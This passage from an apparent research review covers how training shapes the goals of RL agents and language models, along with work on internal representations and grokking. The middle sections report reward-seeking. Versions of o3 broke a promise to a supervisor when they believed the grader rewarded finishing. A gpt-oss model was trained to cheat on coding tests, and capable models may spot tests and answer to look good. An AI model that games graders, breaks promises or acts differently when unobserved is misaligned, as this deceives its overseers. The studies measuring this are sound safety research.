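The choices were nevertheless orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2, so it should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Erratic choices would not fit this pattern.

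Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. This shows that each agent's preferences were consistent, but not that anyone could have foreseen them, because the scores came from the agent's own choices on other pairs.

The agents' preferences also depended on their training in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier work on convolutional networks would suggest, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

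Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and a preference for the new one hardly developed. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore greatly change the final preferences. A developer who knew only the last stage of training would have missed these effects.

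### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a model that has ten changing numbers and simulates training on those instead of on the network's 4.8 million weights.

1. Describe each object by ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. Call this list φ.
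2. Start with ten latent variables, w, all set to the same initial value. They are latent in the sense that nobody observes them directly.
3. Calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. S is a table of numbers, called the saliency matrix, that determines how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another.
4. Turn values into choices. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so with one object in the maze the chance of reaching it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, each outcome's chance is proportional to e raised to its value.
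5. Simulate the first stage of training by changing w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when p is one half, so a larger τ makes the simulated agent less single-minded.
6. Begin the second stage with the values of w that the first stage produced, and repeat for the new goal.
7. Use the final w to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

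S, τ and the starting value together contain 57 adjustable numbers. Brown and Young fitted these numbers to the choices of many agents at once, so all agents share the same values and differ only in their training history.

The mathematics explains why old goals persist. With a single object in the maze, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The last factor gives the direction, which depends only on the current goal's features. The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal's value reaches that point, which is about 1.43 for Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698. If an agent already values one feature of a new goal, the other feature has to add less value to reach 1.43.

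To illustrate the effect with a simplified calculation, suppose the features do not affect one another, all values start at zero and each stage runs until learning stops. Each stage then divides the missing value among the goal's features in proportion to their learning strengths, which were fitted at about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
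|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.81, so only 0.62 is missing. The cross shape receives 0.41 of that, less than half of what it gets when training starts with the red cross. The diamond's value stays at 0.63 because the second stage doesn't lower it. In this simplified model, the agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

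### Predicting agents that the model has not seen

Brown and Young scored their predictions with a loss that is 0 when the predicted chances match the observed frequencies exactly. They compared the full method with one version that ignores the order of the stages and another that uses only the last stage.

| Method | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without extra objects, tested with them |
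|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Fitting each feature's value directly to each agent's own choices gives a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for any method that adds up the values of features. On held-out histories, latent policy gradients achieved about 88 per cent of the possible improvement over the equal-chance baseline without using any behaviour from those agents.

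In the second column of results, which is the most interesting for this debate, a model fitted only to agents with one goal made useful predictions about agents trained on two goals in succession. The table of past results for bracket networks could not make comparable predictions, because it did not describe how training changes a network. However, the model's predictions were worse for two-goal agents than for one-goal agents, and its small advantage over the version that ignores order suggests that the method does not yet capture the effects of order well.

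Brown and Young also report that their method picks the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, but they had fitted the 57 numbers to these same agents. The figure falls to 79.03 per cent when they leave out the chance that the agent reaches neither object.

Each agent had only one random seed, which would be a serious weakness if seeds mattered as much here as they did for the bracket networks. The results give some reason to think they mattered less, because no method based on training history could have predicted the preferences this well if chance had determined whether an agent learned to value red or crosses. The learning process can therefore settle on a goal in a predictable way even when the training data leave it underspecified. It is unclear how often this happens, since Brown and Young used one architecture, one RL algorithm and one kind of maze.

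### Four assumptions for language models

They want to extend the approach to language models, under the name developmental cognitive interpretability. The word "cognitive" refers to goals, beliefs and motivations, which they treat as variables that help to predict behaviour. They do not require each one to correspond to a particular mechanism in the network. The programme depends on four assumptions:

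- A system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has some structure.
- A small number of interpretable variables can capture that structure.
- Information about training is enough to predict how those variables change, without any measurements of the trained system.
- Researchers can learn these relationships from similar systems and apply them to new kinds of training and new situations.

The maze experiment supports all four, within its limits. For language models, direct evidence exists only for the first two. Language models often express fairly consistent preferences between hypothetical outcomes, and models of choice like the one for the maze agents describe these preferences reasonably well. But a language model's behaviour can also depend heavily on specific conditions. For instance, it may misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain cue, and a short list of values might fail to capture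 this.

Nobody has directly shown that the third and fourth assumptions hold in language models, and these are the ones that would let a developer predict behaviour before training. The best indirect evidence is that developers can forecast a language model's loss from its size and data. But loss is an average over text similar to the training data, so forecasting it accurately does little to help predict which goal a model will pursue in a situation that training did not cover.

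### Models that seek reward

In RL for language models, an automated grader scores each answer, and the score becomes the reward. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the second tendency in detail and call it reward-seeking.

This goal is unusually hard to remove with broader training data. Adding levels with the coin in other places would penalise an agent that always runs right. But a model that works out what each grader rewards will score well in every environment with a grader, however varied the environments are. Its behaviour could differ from what developers intend when the grader is flawed or absent, or when the model believes nobody is checking.

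Simply telling the model what the grader wants is not a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer that it thinks will look good. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead. They trained it further on invented articles and textbooks written as if some claim were true. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy read the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's shorter account, defines the grader gap for a behaviour f as

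grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party opposes it) − (rate of f when the preferences are reversed)

Reading about a behaviour may make the model more likely to do it, no matter who is said to prefer it. Both copies read about both behaviours, so the subtraction should largely cancel out that effect.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to require it.

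| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that further RL had improved the model.

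The gap also tended to grow over training when averaged across 14 coding tests in which the two parties disagreed about harmless matters such as quotation marks. The preferences changed much less when the documents set the user against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, with no grader involved. So RL seems to have made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

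To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's gap favoured the party it was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed Kimi K2.5's gap far less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

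The work of Højmark and colleagues has limited bearing on whether the training set-up predicts extrapolation. They found a trend across training without examining o3's representations, but they could measure it only in versions that had already been trained, and they did not predict it beforehand. A developer could use the trend to make forecasts only if it held for other models.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find that RL made it seek reward. This was one person's project for a training course, so it does not cast much doubt on the o3 result. It does count against a general rule that any RL of this kind makes a language model seek reward. A useful theory would have to specify which features of the training determine whether a model seeks reward.

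### Why some traits spread during training

Apollo Research has reorganised its work around finding such a theory. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do, so Apollo now prioritises studying how trends in training shape behaviour. In December 2026 it published a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they tested it on several models and training procedures.

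*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, shared equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in at most 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the limit for each local trick falls to ten updates, but the limit for the general strategy is still 1,000.

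*Physics of RL* bases its argument on a toy mathematical model. In this model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. If large models behave this way, developers could estimate the risk before a run begins, but the paper presents the link to real training as a hypothesis.

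The hypothesis is a problem for anyone who relies on broad training data. Varied data is normally desirable because it makes local shortcuts less effective. But variety could also favour reward-seeking, because a general strategy for pleasing graders benefits from it as much as a sincere attempt to do the task does. Variety alone therefore gives no reason to expect training to produce the sincere strategy instead of reward-seeking.

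The starting point of RL may matter as much as its variety. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's earlier training affects what RL does to it. RL can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces. A behaviour that is slightly more common at first gets more chances to be rewarded, and can come to dominate even when an alternative would earn the same reward. Differences in earlier training might therefore explain why o3 and Olmo 3 responded differently to RL, though no experiment has tested this.

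### Whether ten variables amount to understanding

None of these researchers explains how a network represents a cross or a grader. But latent policy gradients are an account of how something forms during training, and Brown and Young describe their work as developmental. One could say that these researchers understand formation at a coarser level. If so, their success would support the first view in this debate rather than a rival to it.

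Psychology offers a precedent in an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food. Psychologists described this with a simple equation long before anyone could trace it in the brain, and few people would say they had understood nothing about learning. Brown and Young took inspiration from that equation, and their model reproduces the effect, with the cross shape adding little when red is already familiar.

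Latent policy gradients show the first sign of understanding by Biderman and colleagues' standard, since they predict a property from the training set-up. They also suggest interventions. For example, a developer who wanted an agent to care about crosses but not red could avoid starting training with other red objects. But Brown and Young did not use the method to design training that produces a chosen preference, which would have been a harder test than predicting the results of training they had already carried out.

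One objection to calling this understanding is that the most important part of the model is a set of fitted numbers. The saliency matrix shows that crosses have more influence than diamonds, but not why. Singular learning theory at least derives a preference for simple solutions from the shape of the loss. With a new architecture, Brown and Young would probably have to train many more agents and fit the matrix again, so the method depends on observing how similar systems behave out of distribution. Training 298 versions of a frontier language model for this purpose would be infeasible.

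The ten variables may also have no counterpart inside the network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues for describing language models in terms that match how training works, and borrows a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the system that influences its actions. Brown and Young make a weaker claim for their variables, but researchers could test the stronger one by checking whether the strength of some pattern of activity in a maze agent rises and falls with the predicted value of red. Such a search is feasible, since Mini and colleagues, whom Brown and Young cite, used mechanistic interpretability to find circuits connected with the goals of a maze-solving agent.

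The variables do not need to be real for prediction alone, just as the attention heads in Li and colleagues' question models did not need to produce the rule they predicted. Choosing the variables is the greater difficulty. Brown and Young built their objects out of colours and shapes, so they knew which features an agent could come to value. The coin-collecting agent learned to value a direction, which a list of colours and shapes would not have included. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and researchers may have to look inside the network to make one.

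## Whether the same outputs can rest on better or worse representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance always comes with good internal structure. They use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that good representations develop by themselves with more data and computing power. If good performance did always come with good structure, developers would have less reason to look inside a network or study how it developed.

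Kumar and colleagues' fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network in the usual way, towards a fixed objective, tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for adding up pencils and another for adding up chickens. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another. In an image generator, for example, changing the neurons that control hair colour might also alter the trees in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which computes each concept once and keeps separate concepts apart.

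So far, underspecification has concerned networks that agree on familiar data but differ elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues compare networks that give the same output for every input.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network does. Each internal unit's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds its output. Nobody can examine a language model's outputs or internal activity across all possible inputs, because there are far too many.

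Some of the units apply functions that create regular patterns, such as 2e^(−x²) − 1, which equals 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Anything that later units compute from this value alone will be the same on the left and the right. But a network can also draw a symmetric picture by computing each half separately.

The pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then altered and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over time. Users could publish their pictures for others to continue breeding. They found pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple by following whatever looked interesting, with no set target.

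Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to copy the skull image. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its picture looked identical to the original.

Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, many units showed irregular, finely detailed patterns that looked little like a skull, and left-right symmetry did not seem to appear in any of the 12 layers before the output.

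Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. In the trained network, varying any weight just distorted the skull. For the apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem around the top, whereas weights in the trained network that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

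Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had a tidy structure spread across combinations of units, which would not show up in pictures of single units. They redrew its activity along the directions in which it varied most, and found only slightly more order. When they varied groups of weights in random directions, the evolved network still produced meaningful variations on a skull, while the trained one still produced distortions. Networks built only from ReLUs were also disorderly, so the disorder did not depend on the unusual units.

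Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features were built on a symmetric base. Gradient descent, by contrast, trained the network on the finished picture from the start. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the lack of a target mattered more than the evolutionary algorithm, because NEAT produced more bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image to copy.

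This supports the view that how representations form matters, since networks with the same layers and outputs had different internal structure when they were formed in different ways. But Kumar and colleagues could detect the difference from the finished networks alone, although the history helped them explain it.

### Where training data are sparse

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to do the most harm where a network has seen few examples. With plenty of data, a network can learn each case separately, as the trained network did with the two halves of the skull. With little data, it has to apply a principle learned elsewhere. If it has learned that principle only as separate versions for particular cases, it may have none that covers the new case. Fractured representations could also make further learning less efficient. A network that does arithmetic separately for calculus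 and physics would not get better at physics after learning a faster way to do arithmetic in calculus.

Kumar and colleagues expect language models to be clumsy with novel material because data are thinnest at the frontier of knowledge. A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a language model would be strong evidence against this as a general prediction.

The skull experiment does not test the prediction, because the training data included every pixel and left no unfamiliar inputs. Varying the weights shows how a network responds to internal changes, which is relevant to further training, but a network whose output degrades under such changes could still handle new inputs well.

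Most of the evidence Kumar and colleagues offer about large models is behavioural. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the model used different mechanisms for different objects. But a model with a single mechanism for adding could make the same mistake if it misread the numbers in the second question.

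GPT-4 does not make this error. Kumar and colleagues say that its representation of arithmetic may be unified, or may still be fractured but cover more cases. If wrong answers are evidence of fracture, but right answers can also come from a fractured representation, then behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis.

Evidence from inside a network is more convincing. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked the board partly through many narrow rules, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of the network's rules applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and the next two squares were occupied.

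### How far the skull comparison generalises

Picbreeder is an unusual source of networks. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that people curated the process that produced its images, and may well have favoured symmetry. The comparison also favours the evolved network because the skull was that network's own picture, so a tidy way of drawing it was certain to exist. For most tasks, nobody knows whether a tidy solution exists.

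*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models instead of people choosing the pictures. When the researchers altered weights in one resulting skull network, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weights neatly controlled features such as the mouth or eyes. Human choice therefore does not seem necessary to avoid the most disordered representations, though this evidence comes from a single network.

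Gradient descent can also produce better representations than it did in the original comparison. Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections, reset most of its weights and retrained it. Some of the resulting units were symmetric. They also developed a method that prunes a densely connected network by repeatedly removing one of two units with very similar activity and then retraining the rest. It cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining units more regular. Other pruning methods did not make the units more regular, even when they left the same number of weights.

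Do and colleagues scored their networks by disturbing each remaining weight and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The share of weights that passed was highest at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture, and was lower in both shallower and deeper networks. Architecture, as well as the route through training, therefore affects internal structure.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. Two of them had also worked on the skull study. They added a second network, which tries to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so they trained the main network to reduce

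total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how strongly training favours regularity. Networks trained in this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric internal patterns, although the results varied with the random seed, and the networks shown drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Because the extra term rewards regular patterns directly, their appearance is not surprising. It is more informative to ask whether regularity helps a network generalise.

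Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97 and tested them on the rest. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from 0 after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. Networks trained on such problems often grok, meaning that they solve new problems only after a long delay. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent on the test problems, while the best version of the new method needed 8,000.

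The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the result shows much faster generalisation on familiar data, not better extrapolation. Part of the benefit may not depend on the second network learning the main network's patterns, because a second network with fixed random weights also cut the median to 41,000 or 33,000 steps in two of the four versions. If the method worked on large models, developers could use it to improve their internal structure without fully understanding how representations form.

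### Whether capable models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give reasons for optimism in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so a model trained on either could learn about that world.

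Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so broad training narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to be able to learn the best of these representations, and a bias towards simple solutions should steer them away from needlessly complicated ones. If this is right, scale would tend to reduce the redundancy that worries Kumar and colleagues.

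To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues gave two models the same items and found each item's nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common. If an item has ten neighbours in each model and three are the same, it scores 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. The researchers also gave language models captions and vision models the matching pictures, and found that the representations of better language models were more similar to those of the vision models.

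But the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity between representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which picture and measuring how much similarity remained.

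After the correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA, which compares representations as a whole, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each representation using the shortest possible set of connections, and the more capable the models were, the more links they shared. This trend faded when the links also had to match in length.

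Convergence of this kind doesn't show whether representations are fractured. Two models can arrange items in the same way even if one computes a concept once and the other computes it in several places. They can also share a mistake, so if both recognise cows by the grass around them, both may place cows near other animals on grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that similar internal structures may reflect spurious correlations and do not alone show that models represent reality. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to models trained for many tasks, because shortcuts may serve a specialised model better.

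### Shared and separate structure in language models

Looking for shared structure within a single model gives more direct evidence. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, wrote examples of 18 reasoning concepts in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They studied five language models with 1.6 to 8 billion weights. In the middle layers, they found ten directions of activity that distinguished the concepts and carried almost no information about the format.

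When Yuan and Su replaced the activity in those ten directions with activity from the same concept in another format, the models' output stayed 90 to 96 per cent the same. Replacing all the activity preserved only 44 to 56 per cent. A small replacement may preserve the output because it changes little, but removing the ten directions disrupted the models, which suggests that the models use those directions.

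The same experiments show that the sharing is incomplete. Across the full activity, similarity between examples correlated much more strongly with their format (0.43 to 0.53) than with their concept (0.10 to 0.20). Copying activity from English prose into a mathematical version preserved 65 to 73 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens, but copying it into code preserved only 16 to 22 per cent. A model can therefore represent a concept abstractly while also doing a great deal of format-specific processing.

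*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests whether models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to represent another network's activity with a few features from a dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which might suggest that the features depend on the tool. The theory predicts that some of the lost broad features will return in still larger dictionaries. The researchers found examples in two large models that turn text into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. This is some evidence of factored structure, but it doesn't show that a model computes each feature only once.

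Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a model's representation of "walk" as a verb is just the sum of a part for "walk" and a part for verbs. Suppose one number in the model's activity is 3 for "walk" as a noun, 5 for "walk" as a verb, and 4 for "run" as a noun. If the parts add, it should be 6 for "run" as a verb. Any other value means that the representation does not factor, because it includes something specific to the combination.

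Houghton and colleagues found such specific parts in all six pretrained transformers they examined, and the parts grew in later layers. A model may need these parts because real words have peculiar uses. But small ReLU networks also developed them on artificial languages where the word and its class contributed independently. They were detectable in 45 per cent of those runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. They were usually tiny, with a median of about half a per cent of the representation in the widest networks. Ordinary training can therefore create some unnecessary structure, though there is no evidence here that this much would harm generalisation.

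Sheppard and colleagues propose that the amount of data on a topic explains the mixed evidence. Language models have orderly internal patterns for common subjects such as colours and days of the week. Yet GPT-5, a 2025 model, followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well when they were reworded without changing their meaning. If topics with little data have more fractured representations, performance on common topics would be a poor guide to performance on rare ones. Testing this would require a measure of fracture that works in large models, so that researchers could compare how the models represent well-covered and poorly covered topics.

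### What robust behaviour implies about internal structure

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough set of shifts. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing one of them.

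The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose it is worth carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 60 per cent, and it normally rains on a share p of days. Now imagine shifted worlds in which something forces rain on a random share q of days and leaves the others alone. The chance of rain is then

q + (1 − q)p

An optimal agent starts carrying an umbrella when the probability of rain reaches 0.6. If it switches at q = 0.5, then 0.5 + 0.5p = 0.6, so p must be 0.2. The agent's choices therefore reveal how often it normally rains. If clearing the clouds changes the switching point, its choices also reveal that clouds affect rain. Repeating this for every relevant variable recovers the causal model. A slightly suboptimal agent will switch at slightly the wrong point, so the recovered model will also be slightly wrong.

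The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The environment consists of variables with a limited number of possible values, linked by cause and effect.
- The agent's decision affects its reward directly, without changing other variables that affect the reward. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, does not change the weather.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single policy is best under every shift.
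- The agent does nearly as well as possible under a very large set of shifts, including changes to any relevant variable and random mixtures of such changes. It also knows which shift has occurred.

The result also excludes rare cases in which the probabilities balance out exactly. The second assumption rules out many practical agents, such as one that edits files and then works with the results. The fourth assumption is much stricter than requiring good performance on a few new datasets.

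The theorem shows that very broad robustness requires a certain kind of internal knowledge, but not that this knowledge must be well organised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) links fracture to representations that agree on observed data but disagree when someone intervenes on the system. An agent that met the theorem's conditions could not make serious mistakes of that kind. It could still be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, because it could store the same causal fact in ten places as long as all ten copies produced the right answer.

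The theorem also does not require anyone to understand the agent. The network can contain the causal model without a developer knowing where it is or how training produced it. But a developer cannot use the theorem to show that an agent is robust, because the theorem assumes robustness.

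## What the course of training shows that the finished network does not

As the example of the copied weights showed, a network's final weights fix its output for every possible input, whatever its history. Let W be the final weights, H the training history and B the network's behaviour on unfamiliar data. Then

P(B | W, H) = P(B | W)

so anyone who could read the weights completely would gain nothing from the history when predicting behaviour.

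Nobody can read a large network completely. An inspector has only some measurements M, such as attention patterns and test scores, and many different sets of weights would produce the same measurements. The training history H can therefore help predict B, because P(B | M, H) may differ from P(B | M). Comparing training runs seems to have helped with the bracket networks that followed the first-bracket rule, because it pointed to a leftover circuit that the networks' answers on familiar inputs did not reveal.

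This defence of studying training history holds only while we cannot fully inspect the finished network, so better inspection tools would weaken it. Even now, taking more measurements of the finished network might teach us the same thing with less effort. But these objections do not apply during training, when there are no final weights to inspect. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained copies of a model predict what it will end up memorising better than smaller, fully trained models do.

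Researchers study how representations form either by measuring checkpoints or by changing the training and comparing the results. Changing the training gives better evidence about causes, but it requires extra training runs.

### Grokking in modular addition

The best-understood example of how representations form is grokking, the delayed switch from memorising examples to using a general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000. It needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them.

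Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network adds numbers in the way a clock adds hours. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30, the position of 1. To add a and b, the network does the following:

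1. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency.
2. It combines them using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

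A single frequency would barely separate the candidate answers. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, which they applied to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain, and it measures how well the trigonometric mechanism works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when these frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect memorised answers, because memorisation is spread over many frequencies. A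 rise in excluded loss therefore indicates that the network's training answers now depend on the new mechanism.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

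The mechanism therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came during clean-up, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by inspecting the finished network. They also needed the finished network for their progress measures, because they had to know the five frequencies before they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this order of work as typical. From the checkpoints, Nanda and colleagues learned that a gradual internal change lay behind a sudden change in behaviour, but they could not use them to predict when the jump would come. As in Sheppard and colleagues' experiment, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so they did not test extrapolation.

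### What later work on grokking changed

Later researchers found that the clock algorithm is not the only solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar transformer with its attention held constant. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between a and b and worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint was in. The score for an answer c becomes

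|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

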